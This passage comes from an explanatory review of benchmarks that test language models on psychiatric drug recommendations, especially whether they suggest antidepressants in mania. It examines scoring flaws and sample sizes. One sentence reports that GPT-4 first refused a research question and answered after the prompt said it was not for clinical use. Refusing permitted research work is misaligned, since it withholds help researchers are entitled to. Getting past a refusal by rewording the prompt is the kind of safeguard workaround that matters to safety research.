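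| Medication match | n(M ∩ R) / n(M) | 33.34% | 37.71% (Hunyuan-pro) |
| Recommendation coverage | n(M ∩ R) / n(R) | 36.32% | 43.72% (Moonshot-v1-32k) |

The match score is the share of the model's recommended drugs that the patient was discharged on. The coverage rate is the share of the discharge drugs that the model recommended. Listing more drugs can raise a model's coverage rate but usually lowers its match score.

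In an invented example of how safe and unsafe answers are scored, a 60-year-old man is manic on admission, and the reference answer is quetiapine, then lithium.

| Model's list | Top choice | Match | Coverage | Clinical judgement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Olanzapine, valproate | 0 | 0 | 0 | Both drugs treat mania |
| Quetiapine, sertraline | 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 | Sertraline is a clear error |
| Quetiapine, lorazepam | 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 | Lorazepam is a sedative that doctors often add briefly in mania |
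| Lithium, quetiapine | 0 | 1 | 1 | The same two drugs in a different order |

The list with sertraline scores higher than olanzapine and valproate on every measure, although only the sertraline list contains a drug that guidelines advise against in mania. It also ties with the lorazepam list, because the formulas treat every drug outside the reference answer the same way. Wang and colleagues want the task to test cases such as a depressed patient with an irregular heartbeat, for whom amitriptyline, an older antidepressant, could be dangerous. But adding amitriptyline to the correct drug would lower a model's score exactly as much as adding a harmless drug.

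The last row of the table shows how much the top choice score depends on order. Doctors do not normally rank the drugs on a discharge prescription, and the team does not explain how it ranked them. About a third of the drugs models recommended appeared somewhere in the reference answer, so a model's first choice probably did so at least as often. But that choice matched the first reference drug only about one time in ten, so some of the failures are probably disagreements about order.

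The model's list is ambiguous too. A ranked list might mean "start with olanzapine, and try quetiapine if it fails", whereas a discharge prescription lists drugs that the patient takes together. The prompt asked for both a ranking and any combinations, but the match score doesn't distinguish fallbacks from additions. A model that sensibly offered three alternatives could therefore score lower than one that offered a single drug.

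An average of 10.64% is about 32 of 300 patients, but the models' advice for the other 268 was not necessarily bad. Picking one drug at random from the list of 34 would match the first reference drug about 3% of the time. Always naming the most commonly prescribed drug would do better, possibly as well as some of the models, but the paper does not make this comparison.

The top choice scores also don't separate the models well. Hunyuan-lite matched the doctor's first drug for 47 of the 300 patients (15.67%), and GPT-4 did so for 39 (13.00%). Each of these figures has a standard error (the typical size of a chance deviation) of about two percentage points, so a gap this small could easily be luck. A model can evidently match the doctor's first drug even if it diagnoses poorly, since Hunyuan-lite had the lowest score of all 16 models on the diagnosis task, at 31.50%, while GPT-4 had the highest,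 at 56.06%.

### The six categories of error

PsychBench also assessed whether the models' recommendations were clinically feasible, and sorted the errors and inappropriate suggestions into six categories. This part of the study is more informative about safety than the scores are.

| Category | Share of errors |
|---|---|
| Conflict with the current condition | 33% |
| Overtreatment | 24% |
| Too little attention to side effects | 18% |
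| Disregard of treatment history | 14% |
| Mistakes in combining drugs | 6% |
| Basic mistakes in using a drug | 4% |

The shares add up to 99% because of rounding. The top row includes the antidepressant error, but Wang and colleagues say only that conflicts "often" involved it, so the share of errors due to antidepressants in mania or psychosis is unknown. The share for mania alone is probably well below 33%, since psychotic patients outnumbered manic ones.

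Combination and basic usage errors together make up only a tenth of the total. The researchers take this as a sign that the models know psychiatric pharmacology fairly well and have more trouble applying it to a particular patient. That seems plausible, but the models were also limited to a list of common psychiatric drugs, which ruled out some errors, such as recommending ibuprofen to someone on lithium.

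These percentages are shares of the errors reviewers found, so they do not show how often models gave patients a treatment that conflicted with their condition. The same 33% share could come from very different conflict rates. Suppose reviewers found 100 errors, of which 33 were conflicts, with at most one error per answer. The conflict rate would be 3.3% if they had read 1,000 answers and 22% if they had read 150. If only 60 of those 150 answers were about manic or psychotic patients, and all the conflicts were among them, the rate for the patients at risk would be 55%.

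The share of errors that are conflicts can also rise while a model becomes safer. If a developer eliminated all 24 overtreatment errors from that set of 100 and changed nothing else, conflicts would go from 33% of errors to 43%, even though their number stayed the same.

The paper does not report how many answers were reviewed, so readers cannot convert the shares of errors into error rates. Sixteen models and 300 patients make 4,800 answers for each style of prompt, so many that the psychiatrists may have reviewed only a sample. The rounded percentages would fit a total as small as 49 errors, divided into 16, 12, 9, 7, 3 and 2, but they would also fit many larger totals. If there were only 49 errors, the true share of conflicts could plausibly be anywhere from about 21% to 47%, and conflicts would outnumber cases of overtreatment by only four.

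The paper also leaves out which models produced the errors, who classified them and how often two raters agreed. One bad model could account for many of the conflicts. It is unclear how raters handled an answer with several faults. For example, recommending sertraline for a manic patient who has already become manic on it twice is both a conflict with the current condition and a failure to consider treatment history.

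PsychBench also does not grade errors by severity. The side-effect category could cover both a drug likely to cause some weight gain and a drug likely to disturb the heart rhythm, and each would count as one error. A rater who applied the conflict category literally could also mark an antidepressant for psychotic depression as a clash with psychotic symptoms, even though it is part of the standard treatment. The researchers know the difference, because elsewhere they praise models for suggesting an antidepressant with an antipsychotic for a depressed patient with slight psychotic symptoms, but it is unknown whether every rater made the same distinction.

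### Misjudged symptoms

A model might recommend an antidepressant in mania because it has not recognised the mania. The diagnosis task somewhat supports this explanation. Models had to choose from 77 ICD-10 diagnoses, many of which specify the patient's current state. They received 1 point for the exact code, 0.5 for the right illness but the wrong subtype, and 0 otherwise. The average score was 48.54%.

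Misjudged symptoms accounted for 64% of the diagnostic errors. Most of these involved wrongly diagnosed or missed psychosis, or mistakes about depressive and manic symptoms in bipolar disorder. Another 18% came from misjudging the course of the illness, such as confusing a first depressive episode with recurrent depression. Errors about severity accounted for 11% and unclear diagnoses for 6%.

The half points make the diagnosis score less useful for judging safety. Suppose a model classified the man in the opening case as having bipolar disorder with severe depression and no psychosis (code F31.4), when he is manic with psychotic symptoms (F31.2). It would get 0.5 for recognising bipolar disorder, even though mistaking his mania for depression would make sertraline seem like a reasonable treatment.

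Wang and colleagues attribute the drug errors mainly to misjudged symptoms and poor knowledge of prescribing guidelines. This is an inference, because they measured diagnostic and drug errors in separate tasks and did not report whether a model that missed a patient's mania also recommended an antidepressant for that patient. A model could identify mania correctly and still recommend the wrong drug. Comparing each patient's results on the two tasks would show how often drug errors occur with and without a diagnostic error.

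*Benchmarking large language models against practicing clinicians on psychopathological assessment* (Lenz, Naamanka and colleagues, 2026) has since tested symptom recognition separately. Ten models rated 100 features of a patient's mental state from transcripts of three simulated interviews, on depression, mania and schizophrenia, and 108 clinicians made the same ratings. Neither group had to choose a drug. *Study Provides Initial Evidence of AI's Potential in Psychopathological Assessment* (2026), from the German science news service idw, presents the study as encouraging and notes that most of the clinicians were early in their careers. But three simulated interviews are a small sample, and a transcript of one conversation is much simpler than six years of notes.

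### Step-by-step prompting

PsychBench tested whether telling models to examine the patient's state first would improve their drug recommendations. All three medication scores fell with this chain-of-thought prompting, in which the prompt tells the model to reason in steps before answering. Models had to consider the patient's condition, symptoms, test results, side effects, interactions and treatment protocols before they recommended anything.

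| Score | Direct answer | Step by step |
|---|---|---|
| Top choice alignment | 10.65% | 9.15% |
| Medication match | 35.27% | 28.53% |
| Recommendation coverage | 38.11% | 33.62% |

The figures for direct answers differ slightly from the main averages because the prompts were different. The main averages appear to come from prompts that included one randomly chosen solved case, while the prompts for both columns here included none. Match and coverage scores were about two points lower with the solved case, so adding it evidently did not improve the choice of drugs.

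The researchers then read the step-by-step answers and found that the models summarised earlier drugs and their effects accurately, but tended to recommend drugs already in the record even when the results had been poor. In some answers, a model noted that a drug had worked badly but did not change the treatment. The psychiatrists' discharge prescriptions overlapped less with earlier drugs because the doctors adjusted the treatment more often.

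The team measured the fall in scores but based its explanation on reading the answers, and it does not say how many answers repeated a failed drug. The explanation fits another of the team's findings. In the task on ruling out similar illnesses, a model might identify repeated depressive episodes in a patient's history and still not diagnose recurrent depression. In both tasks, the model extracted the relevant fact but did not use it. So even when a model accurately summarizes past treatment, a doctor should not assume that its recommendation takes that summary into account.

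The match score fell by 19% in relative terms, compared with 12% for the coverage rate. This may be because models listed more drugs when they reasoned in steps, which would also increase the risk of overtreatment. The averages alone aren't enough to confirm this, and PsychBench does not report the length of the lists.

None of the 16 models came from the later generation trained to reason at length before answering. Prompting a 2024 model to reason step by step only crudely approximates what those models do, so the result may not apply to them.

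### Longer records

On the drug task, scores fell as the records became longer. The team grouped the models by context window, the amount of text that a model can take in at once, and scores fell in all four groups. Most inputs were between 2,500 and 3,500 Chinese words, and the smallest window was 8,000 tokens (the pieces of text that a model processes), so for most patients the problem was probably not that the record was too long to fit.

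This pattern fits the idea that old notes on depression distract a model from a new note on mania, but the comparison can't separate the effect of a long record from that of a difficult case. Patients with long records usually have long illnesses and many failed treatments, which makes choosing a drug harder for a psychiatrist too. Researchers could separate the two effects by giving a model the same patient's record with and without the older notes and checking whether it still recommends the antidepressant. PsychBench does not include that experiment.

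Longer inputs lowered scores on some tasks but raised them when models had to distinguish between similar illnesses. On the diagnosis task, models with larger context windows did worse as records grew, then recovered beyond about 6,000 words. Extra detail can evidently help with recognising an illness, but the drug task may be harder because the model has to determine which old details still matter.

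Models were also fairly good at finding facts in long records, averaging 82.11% on multiple-choice questions about details such as the dose on a particular day. Models with context windows of 32,000 tokens or more were least accurate when the answer lay between a fifth and two fifths of the way through the record. This tendency to miss material in the middle of a long text, known as "lost in the middle", could cause a model to overlook an old episode of mania or a drug that had already failed, but the team did not test its effect on drug choice.

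### Medical training

Developers often try to improve a general model by training it further on specialised text, which is called fine-tuning. Wang and colleagues compared HuatuoGPT2, a small model with extra medical training, with Baichuan2, a small general model built on the same base. The medical model had a better match score, but it did no better or slightly worse on top choice, coverage and diagnosis.

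The researchers suggest that the training text was too broad. Developers of medical models typically train them on medical articles, encyclopaedias and online consultations, which contain little about how psychiatrists adjust treatment over several years. However, one pair of small models is weak evidence for that explanation and gives little indication of what better psychiatric data might achieve.

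Members of the same team later trained a model, PsychFound, on psychiatric texts selected by experts and on 64,588 Chinese health records. *A domain-adapted large language model to support clinicians in psychiatric clinical practice* (Wang, Liu and Jin, *Nature Machine Intelligence*) reports that PsychFound had the best overall performance of 22 models across three tests of professional knowledge and five clinical tasks, although it is no larger than HuatuoGPT2. This suggests that the problem in the early fine-tuning result was more the training data than fine-tuning itself. Still, diagnosis, summaries and drug choice all contribute to the overall rank, so a model can come first without recommending drugs safely in mania.

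The team also proposed retrieval-augmented generation, in which a model looks up guidelines before it answers, but did not test it in PsychBench. The right guideline would help a model that does not know which drugs treat mania, but a model that has mistaken mania for depression might look up the wrong one.

### Newer benchmarks

More recent benchmarks do not measure how often models make dangerous recommendations for manic and psychotic patients, which remains the main gap. *MentalSeek-Dx* (2026) introduces a larger set of 712 psychiatric records from hospitals, but tests only diagnosis. It also excludes patients with more than one disorder, incomplete investigations or an ambiguous conclusion. These exclusions make the correct diagnosis more certain, but they remove many of the patients for whom the choice of drug is hardest.

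*PsychiatryBench* (Fouda, Hassan and colleagues, 2025), a separate benchmark with a similar name, does cover treatment. It is based on psychiatric textbooks and casebooks instead of hospital records. The journal version, published in April 2026, has 5,188 questions in eleven tasks, including treatment planning and follow-up. The researchers tested GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and other models newer than those in PsychBench. They still found substantial gaps in consistency and safety, particularly in managing patients and in follow-up over several turns of conversation.

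That result suggests that newer models still make treatment errors, but it does not show how often they recommend an antidepressant in mania. Textbook cases are also tidier than hospital records, since an author has already chosen which details to include. Wang and colleagues say that all of PsychBench's data and code are available on GitHub, so researchers could run the drug task on current models. They would need to identify the patients who were manic at admission and count how many of them the models recommended an antidepressant for.

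## Tests on written cases with expert answers

PsychBench's scores did not separate dangerous wrong drugs from harmless ones. In studies led by Roy Perlis, a psychiatrist at Massachusetts General Hospital, the reference answers list the drugs that experts consider good and poor for each vignette. Researchers can therefore count how often a model misses the best drug and, separately, how often it recommends a poor one. In the largest of these studies, adding a treatment guideline to the prompt made GPT-4 Turbo much better at picking the best drug, but no better at avoiding poor ones.

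### Ten cases of depression

*Application of GPT-4 to select next-step antidepressant treatment in major depression* (Perlis, 2023) tested GPT-4 on ten vignettes about adults whose first antidepressant had not worked. The model at first declined to give medical advice, but it answered once the prompt stated that the question was not for clinical use. It rated each antidepressant on a list as the best choice, a good choice, a less good choice, or a bad or contraindicated one. Perlis ran each vignette five times, varying the patient's age and some irrelevant medications, for a total of 50 runs.

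The model rated an optimal drug among the best choices in 38 runs (76%). In 24 runs (48%), it rated at least one poor or contraindicated drug as best or good. The second figure is the share of runs with any such error, not the share of recommendations that were poor, because the model had to grade every drug on the list and one error was enough for a run to count.

The poor choices also varied from run to run. The model made a poor choice in all five runs for two vignettes, in four runs for two others, in three runs for one, and in only one run for another three. These runs account for all 24 poor choices, so the other two vignettes must have had none, although Perlis writes that only one vignette was free of them. A researcher who ran each vignette once would have had an 80% chance of missing the error in each of the three vignettes where it appeared only once.

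Perlis also read the model's explanations. In one run, the explanation listed seizures as a risk of bupropion, but the model still rated the drug a good option for a patient who had had seizures. The model often favoured drugs that cause weight gain for patients with obesity, even when its explanation listed that side effect. Some explanations included risks that don't exist, such as an interaction between SSRIs and the antibiotic amoxicillin. These errors are less obviously harmful than missed risks, but they can keep a patient from getting a useful drug.

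In an earlier survey with the same vignettes, clinicians selected an optimal drug 36% of the time. The model's 76% is not directly comparable, because the model could put several drugs in its top category.

### Bipolar depression, with and without a guideline

*Clinical decision support for bipolar depression using large language models* (2024) was a larger study and had a control condition. Perlis, Goldberg and colleagues wrote 50 vignettes about currently depressed people with bipolar I or II. They based the mix of treatments on hospital records and included other illnesses, current and past drugs, earlier course of illness, and distracting details such as the patient's occupation.

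Three specialists, each with more than 20 years of experience in mood disorders, ranked the five best next drugs for every vignette and named the five worst or contraindicated ones. The drug with the best average rank was the optimal choice. A drug counted as poor if at least one specialist listed it as one of the worst or contraindicated.

GPT-4 Turbo then ranked its own five best drugs under two conditions. The prompt contained the task and the vignette, and in one condition it also contained the section on drug treatment of depression from the US Veterans Administration's 2023 guideline for bipolar disorder. The model could not search the web in either condition. The researchers ran each vignette 20 times per condition, five times each with the patient described as a Black man, a Black woman, a white man and a white woman, for a total of 1,000 runs per condition.

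For comparison, 27 community clinicians who treat bipolar disorder answered some of the same vignettes. Ten were psychiatrists and 12 were psychiatric nurse practitioners.

| Result | Model alone | Model with guideline | Community clinicians |
|---|---|---|---|
| Optimal drug ranked first | 23.4% | 50.8% | 23.1% |
| Optimal drug in top three | 72.4% | 84.4% | 49.0% |
| Optimal drug in top five | 90.6% | 94.9% | 58.4% |
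| Average number of drugs shared with the experts' five | 2.8 | 3.7 | 2.2 |
| At least one poor choice among the five | 10.8% | 12.0% | 24.4% |

Giving the model the guideline more than doubled the share of runs in which it ranked the optimal drug first. Much of this gain came from moving the drug higher in the list, since the unaided model already included it among its five suggestions in 90.6% of runs. The gain therefore matters much less if a doctor considers all five suggestions than if the doctor reads only the first.

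Poor choices were slightly more common with the guideline, but the difference could easily be due to chance (p = 0.4). They were less common in both conditions than among the clinicians, whose lists included a poor choice in 24.4% of cases according to the paper's table and 22.0% according to its text. The figure for psychiatrists alone was 23.9%.

The comparison with clinicians has a wide margin of error, with a confidence interval of 17.7% to 31.1% for their rate of poor choices. The clinicians were volunteers from a training course and worked without the guideline. The researchers offered each of them 20 vignettes, which would have given about 11 answers per vignette if everyone had finished, but the median was four, so many evidently stopped early. Still, the unaided model made poor choices less than half as often as the clinicians, so anyone who cites its 10.8% rate as a reason not to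 use a model should also consider how often clinicians make the same kind of error.

### Whether the guideline made the advice safer

Perlis and colleagues write that adding knowledge to the prompt "diminishes likelihood of contraindicated recommendations". They say this after comparing their results with the 2023 test, in which the model made a poor choice in 48% of runs without any guideline. The guideline may not explain the whole drop from 48% to 12%, because the 2024 study also used a newer model, a different illness and different experts, and had the model name five drugs instead of grading a whole list.

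The study's own control condition is a much better test of the guideline's effect, because only the prompt changed. The rate was 10.8% without the guideline and 12.0% with it, so something other than the guideline reduced the rate from 48%.

The model did make slightly fewer poor recommendations with the guideline, 120 out of 5,000 compared with 140 out of 5,000 without it. It named two poor drugs in 32 runs without the guideline, and never more than one per run with it. This is a small improvement if a patient might receive any drug on the list, but the share of patients exposed to at least one poor option did not fall.

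Guidelines rank drugs mainly for a typical patient with a given condition, but a drug is often a poor choice because of something particular to one patient. This may be why a guideline would improve the model's first choice without removing the poor ones. For example, lithium is a first-line drug for bipolar I depression in the Canadian and international guideline, but it is risky for someone with failing kidneys. A model that followed the ranking without checking the patient's kidney function would still recommend it. The paper does not list the poor drugs that the model named, so this explanation is untested, and it is unknown how many of those drugs were antidepressants.

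The 1,000 runs also make the results look more precise than they are. They come from only 50 cases, run 20 times each, and the researchers set the model to vary its answers as little as possible, so an error in one run would tend to recur in the other 19. The published rate of poor choices with the guideline is 12%, with a confidence interval of 10% to 14%. If that 12% meant six cases out of 50, the interval would be roughly 6% to 24%. With so few cases, the study could have missed a moderate benefit or harm from the guideline.

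The 20 runs help check for bias. With the guideline, the model ranked the optimal drug first for 53.2% of white men and 48.4% of Black women, a statistically significant difference. It made poor choices for 13.2% of white men and 10.4% of Black women, so Black women were not at a disadvantage on that measure.

### How far the experts agreed

The specialists who supplied the reference answers often disagreed with each other. Perlis and colleagues measured agreement with Cohen's kappa, which corrects for matches that would occur by chance:

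κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means agreement no better than chance. Between pairs of experts with decades of experience, kappa ranged from 0.10 to 0.22. If two experts would name the same drug 16% of the time by chance, these values mean they agreed in about 24% to 34% of cases.

The model with the guideline had a kappa of 0.31 against the experts' combined ranking, higher than the agreement between any two experts. This does not show that the model was better than the experts, because a combined ranking reduces the effect of each person's unusual preferences and so is easier to match than any one person's ranking. The researchers also did not score each expert against the combined ranking of the other two.

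Kappa can also show whether the model simply learned to name popular drugs. The published figures imply chance agreement of about 16% for the unaided model and 29% for the model with the guideline. The second is higher because the guideline directed the model towards drugs that the experts often favoured. But agreement beyond chance also rose, from about 8 percentage points to 22, so popular drugs explain only part of the gain.

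One of the three experts had helped write treatment guidelines, which might have biased the reference answers towards guideline advice. The results were similar when the researchers left that expert out.

Disagreement affects the list of poor drugs even more, because a drug was included if any one expert named it. Each expert named five, so a vignette could have from five poor drugs, if all three experts agreed, to 15, if their lists didn't overlap. The experts had to name five even if they considered only two dangerous, so some drugs may be on the list because they were the weakest of the remaining options. A drug that two experts ranked among the best could also count as poor if the third named it.

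This is especially likely with antidepressants, whose value in bipolar depression is disputed. A specialist who distrusts them might put sertraline among the five worst drugs for a patient, while another specialist would prescribe it.

However, counting every objection preserves warnings that a majority vote would discard, such as when only one of the three experts notices an interaction. Researchers could report two rates, one for drugs that any expert rejected and one for drugs that all of them rejected. They could also ask each expert to mark a drug as dangerous or merely inferior. The combined 12% doesn't show how many of the model's poor choices would have harmed a patient.

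Other researchers have built expert disagreement into the score. *Single-turn emergency psychiatric triage across 15 frontier AI chatbots* (2026) tested chatbots on how urgently patients needed care, using 112 vignettes. Fifty clinicians supplied the reference answers, and pairs of them agreed 63.1% of the time. If at least 75% of the ratings for a vignette were the same, only that answer counted as correct. For borderline cases, either of two neighbouring levels of urgency was accepted. A test of drug recommendations could also accept several answers where experts are divided, though the method would need changing because drugs have no such natural order.

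Lamparth, Grabb and colleagues (2025), in *Moving Beyond Medical Exams*, went further with a set of 203 questions called MENTAT, written by US psychiatrists. For questions on triage and record-keeping, where reasonable doctors differ, eight experts rated each of five possible answers from 0 to 100. The researchers converted the ratings into a strength β for each answer. In the basic form of their model, the probability that an expert prefers answer i to answer j is

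P(i preferred to j) = 1 / (1 + e^(βⱼ − βᵢ))

Two equally strong answers give 50%, and a difference of 2 gives 88%. The full version also adjusts for how strictly or leniently each expert rates. One of the experts then identified plainly wrong answers, and the team set the probability of those answers to zero. This separates answers that experts dispute from answers that nobody should give, a distinction missing from the list of poor drugs in the bipolar study.

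MENTAT's 47 treatment questions instead have a single correct answer each, which a second clinician checked. The models averaged 74% on these questions, and those from OpenAI and Anthropic averaged 92%. The same companies' models averaged 48% on triage questions, where the answers were ambiguous. A high score on treatment questions may therefore partly reflect the choice of questions with one clear answer.

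The multiple-choice format makes the task easier because the model only has to recognise the right drug among five options. Lamparth and colleagues found that models with high multiple-choice scores could still give free-form answers that differed considerably from the experts' choice. Lamparth and colleagues also scored every wrong treatment answer the same way, so the 8% of answers that were wrong could be harmless second choices or dangerous drugs.

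### Treatment-resistant depression

A later study from Perlis's group, *Clinical decision support for pharmacologic management of treatment-resistant depression* (Perlis, Verhaak and colleagues, 2025), found no poor choices by the model it tested, Qwen 2.5 7B. The researchers wrote 20 vignettes about adults whose depression had persisted despite treatment, and two experts evaluated each one. The model is small enough to run on a hospital's own computers, and its prompt included a summary of treatment guidelines.

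| Who answered | Matches with the optimal drug | Rate | Kappa |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model with guideline summary | 114 of 320 | 35.6% | 0.34 |
| Community clinicians | 12 of 91 | 13.2% | 0.10 |
| A second group of experts | 9 of 140 | 6.4% | 0.03 |

The model made no poor choices, which is encouraging, but the 320 runs again come from a small number of cases. If the true rate were 12% of cases, as in the bipolar study, a sample of 20 cases would contain no poor choices about 8% of the time. Two experts would also list fewer poor drugs than three. The abstract gives no result for the model without the guideline summary, so the study does not show that the summary prevented poor choices.

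The second group of experts matched the reference answer in only 6.4% of cases, barely more often than chance. They were also specialists in drug treatment, so poor knowledge is unlikely to explain the result. Several drugs are probably reasonable once the standard ones have failed, and the "optimal" drug reflects the preferences of the two people who ranked it. A model that scores 35.6% on this test is evidently good at predicting those preferences, perhaps because the model and the two people relied on similar guidelines. Only a clinical trial can show whether patients would do better on the drugs the model recommends.

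For safety, an agreed list of drugs to avoid would be more useful than an agreed best drug. The second experts' 6.4% concerns only the best choice, and people who disagree about the best of ten reasonable drugs may well agree about the few dangerous ones. None of these studies reports how well experts agreed on the poor choices.

### Schizophrenia

All the patients in Perlis's studies were depressed, so evidence on psychosis comes from other tests, which are smaller or less precise. Levkovich (2025), in *Evaluating Diagnostic Accuracy and Treatment Efficacy in Mental Health*, compared answers from Gemini, Claude, ChatGPT-3.5 and ChatGPT-4 with those that 1,536 Australian GPs, psychiatrists and psychologists had given to the same vignettes in an earlier survey. Two of the six vignettes described schizophrenia, one early and one chronic.

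ChatGPT-4 identified early schizophrenia in 55% of its answers and chronic schizophrenia in 67%, while the professionals scored 95% on both. The other three models scored between 85% and 100%. Part of the reason for ChatGPT-4's lower scores may be the scoring method. Levkovich searched each answer for the words "schizophrenia" or "psychosis", which would miss an answer such as "a psychotic disorder", but also checked the results by hand.

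The antidepressant row in the paper's table of treatment results is probably mislabelled. According to that row, 85% of ChatGPT-4's answers and 30% of Claude's recommended antidepressants for early schizophrenia. But so did 97% of psychiatrists, and 99% recommended them for chronic schizophrenia. Those figures would be normal for antipsychotics, which the table does not list at all.

If the row describes antipsychotics, Claude's 30% would mean that it usually failed to recommend the main treatment for early schizophrenia, and ChatGPT-4's 85% would be close to normal practice. Until someone checks the row against the original survey, it is not evidence that models overprescribe antidepressants in psychosis.

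GPT-4 did better with cases of schizophrenia that had not responded to standard drugs. In *Evaluating the relevance of ChatGPT in responding to clinical cases*, Zaouali and Anes (2026) gave it five such cases, and two senior psychiatrists compared its answers with three sets of guidelines. The model recommended clozapine, the usual choice for these patients, and monitoring for its side effects. Some answers were vague about how to raise the dose, which matters because doctors have to introduce clozapine gradually. The study is a conference abstract and gives no count of errors. A less favourable review, *ChatGPT Clinical Use in Mental Health Care*, reports that ChatGPT's advice became worse in complex cases, including the management of schizophrenia, and was sometimes potentially harmful, but it cites only one study for this.

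Scoring against guidelines, as Zaouali and Anes did, avoids the quirks of a small expert panel but can give different results from scoring against doctors' actual choices. In Rojnic Kuzman (2026), *Psychiatrist treatment choices in schizophrenia according to clinical vignettes*, 454 psychiatrists and trainees from 35 European countries agreed moderately or strongly about drugs for a first episode of psychosis, but followed guidelines only moderately. A model's answers could therefore match those of most psychiatrists and still lose marks against a guideline, or the reverse.

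A panel that disagrees about the diagnosis is unlikely to supply a reliable list of drugs to avoid. *Schizophrenia treatment preferences of psychiatrists versus guidelines*, a fuller account of the same survey, reports such disagreement over a vignette describing attenuated psychosis syndrome, in which a person has mild or brief psychotic symptoms. Only 15.2% of participants recognised it, and 32.2% answered "I don't know".

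### Current mania

Neither the 2023 nor the 2024 study shows whether a model would recommend sertraline to the man in the opening case. The bipolar vignettes come closest, because the model had to consider a diagnosis in which antidepressants need caution. But the patients in them were all depressed, so a model that assumed everyone with bipolar disorder was currently depressed would have scored just as well.

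*ChatGPT versus expert psychiatrist in managing mixed mania* (Zaouali and Anes, 2026) compared GPT-4 with a senior psychiatrist on two vignettes of manic patients who also had depressive symptoms. Two other psychiatrists judged the answers. GPT-4 got one of the two diagnoses right, and the senior psychiatrist got both. The judges rated adherence to guidelines at 65% for GPT-4 and 95% for the senior psychiatrist.

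The model suggested first-line mood stabilisers, but the judges' main criticism of its drug choices was that they did too little for the depressive symptoms. Adding an antidepressant would be the obvious way to do more, but in a mixed state it would be an error. The abstract does not report whether the model recommended one or what the judges would have preferred. Two vignettes are too few to estimate an error rate.

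There are few larger studies of this kind. Leung, Johnson and colleagues (2026), in *Generative Large Language Models in Mental Health Care Settings*, searched the literature up to March 2026 and found 66 studies of general-purpose models. Four of these concerned bipolar or other mood disorders, and five concerned schizophrenia or psychosis. Of the 14 studies on clinical decisions, 13 used vignettes, and the reviewers rated the certainty of that evidence as low. Few of the 66 studies tested recent models, which may make far fewer of these errors or different ones.

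## Constructed tests of contraindications, interactions and side effects

Hospital records and expert vignettes contain few manic patients, so a model can score well on them while rarely being tested on the choice in the opening case. Researchers can make sure that choice comes up by constructing their own cases. They start from a known danger, such as giving an antidepressant in mania, describe a patient at risk, and include the dangerous drug among the options with some reason to choose it.

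*MentalArena* (2024), a paper on training models for psychiatric diagnosis and treatment, includes an exam question about a patient who became grandiose, distractible and erratic after starting an SSRI for depression, and who has since received another drug, probably lithium. The options for the next step are clonazepam (a sedative), restarting the SSRI, valproic acid (a form of valproate), and tests of thyroid and kidney function. Restarting the SSRI is the tempting wrong answer, since it is the patient's regular medicine and the patient has been depressed.

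The paper shows two answers to the question, and neither chooses the SSRI. One chooses valproic acid. The other, from the model the researchers had trained, rejects the SSRI because it could worsen the mania, and chooses the tests because lithium can affect the thyroid and kidneys. An ordinary exam score would treat the SSRI like any harmless wrong answer, so a safety test has to count how often models choose the contraindicated drug.

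### Simulated consultations

To create the test cases in *RxSafeBench*, Zhao, Xu and colleagues (2025) collected information from medical websites on what each drug treats, which patients should not take it, and which other drugs it interacts with. Their database has 6,725 contraindications and 28,781 interactions. A language model, following separate instructions for psychiatry, surgery and other departments, then wrote a large number of doctor-patient conversations that each contain one of these risks.

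Each conversation leads to a question with three drugs as options. One is unrelated to the patient's complaint, one treats the complaint but is unsafe for this patient, and one treats it safely. In the paper's example of an unsafe choice, a model recommends pregabalin for nerve pain without accounting for the patient's history of heart disease.

GPT-4 scored about 6,000 cases for realism, quality of dialogue and correctness of the options, and the researchers kept the best. The final test has 1,063 contraindication cases and 1,380 interaction cases. The table shows the percentage of cases in which each model chose the safe drug.

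| Model | Contraindications, all | Contraindications, psychiatry | Interactions, all | Interactions, psychiatry |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2-7B | 37.5 | 27.5 | 26.4 | 25.5 |
| Qwen2-72B | 43.2 | 29.7 | 28.4 | 30.0 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 44.6 | 33.3 | 22.3 | 12.0 |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 34.0 | 29.7 | 23.7 | 22.7 |
| Llama-3.1-405B | 46.0 | 40.8 | 27.1 | 32.0 |
| GPT-4 | 42.9 | 34.1 | 30.4 | 30.9 |
| ChatGLM-Turbo | 45.8 | 37.4 | 29.1 | 31.8 |
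| DeepSeek-R1 | 59.3 | 57.1 | 38.1 | 43.6 |
| Average | 44.2 | 36.2 | 28.2 | 28.6 |

The average model did worse on interactions than random guessing among the three options, which would score about 33%. A model that lacked the relevant knowledge but could rule out the unrelated drug would score about 50%. A score below 33% means that something drew the models towards a wrong option. Most likely, they chose the drug that fitted the complaint without considering what else the patient was taking. But Zhao and colleagues report only the share of correct answers, so it is unclear how many of the wrong answers were the unsafe drug.

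Errors in the answer key could also explain part of the result. The researchers chose as the safe option another drug for the same complaint whose database entry did not list the risk in question. If the entry was incomplete, the "safe" drug could be just as dangerous. GPT-4 checked the options, but the paper describes no review by doctors, and GPT-4 chose the wrong drug in most cases when it took the test.

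DeepSeek-R1 did best by a wide margin on contraindications, but it still failed to choose the safe drug in about 40% of those cases. It is the only one of the eight models trained to reason at length before answering, so such training may help with safety, although step-by-step prompting lowered scores in PsychBench.

All eight models did worse on psychiatric contraindications than on contraindications overall. The percentages imply 91 psychiatric cases, so a single model's score could easily be off by ten points, and a few badly written cases would lower every model's score.

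### Questions from real prescriptions

Chen, Jiang and colleagues (2026) drew the 1,547 questions in *RxEval* from the records of 584 patients at a US hospital and constructed only the wrong answers. Each question covers one moment when a doctor prescribed something new. The model receives the patient's history, allergies and home medication, along with a timeline of test results, scans, procedures and earlier prescriptions. It must choose every appropriate drug from a list that gives doses and routes, such as by mouth or into a vein.

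To create the wrong options, a language model writes out the reasons for a doctor's prescription step by step, and a check confirms that each fact is in the record. The model then leaves out or changes one step and names the drug that would follow. In one example, a scan shows pneumonia, the patient is allergic to penicillin, and the doctor prescribes the antibiotic levofloxacin. Without the allergy, a natural choice is amoxicillin-clavulanate, which contains a penicillin, so that becomes a wrong option.

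A final check removes options that a model could reject without reading the record. Nitrofurantoin, for example, does not treat pneumonia in anyone. Each question has five wrong options. A doctor reviewed 95 of them and judged 92 clearly inappropriate and three debatable.

The instructions for creating wrong options allow drugs that would suit a different phase of treatment but not the current one. Recommending sertraline during mania is this type of error. The instructions also allow drugs that the patient simply does not need, so the wrong options vary in how much harm they would do.

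Chen and colleagues tested 16 models and calculated several scores. Precision is the equivalent of PsychBench's match score, the share of the model's chosen drugs that were correct, and recall is the equivalent of its coverage rate. The F1 score combines them:

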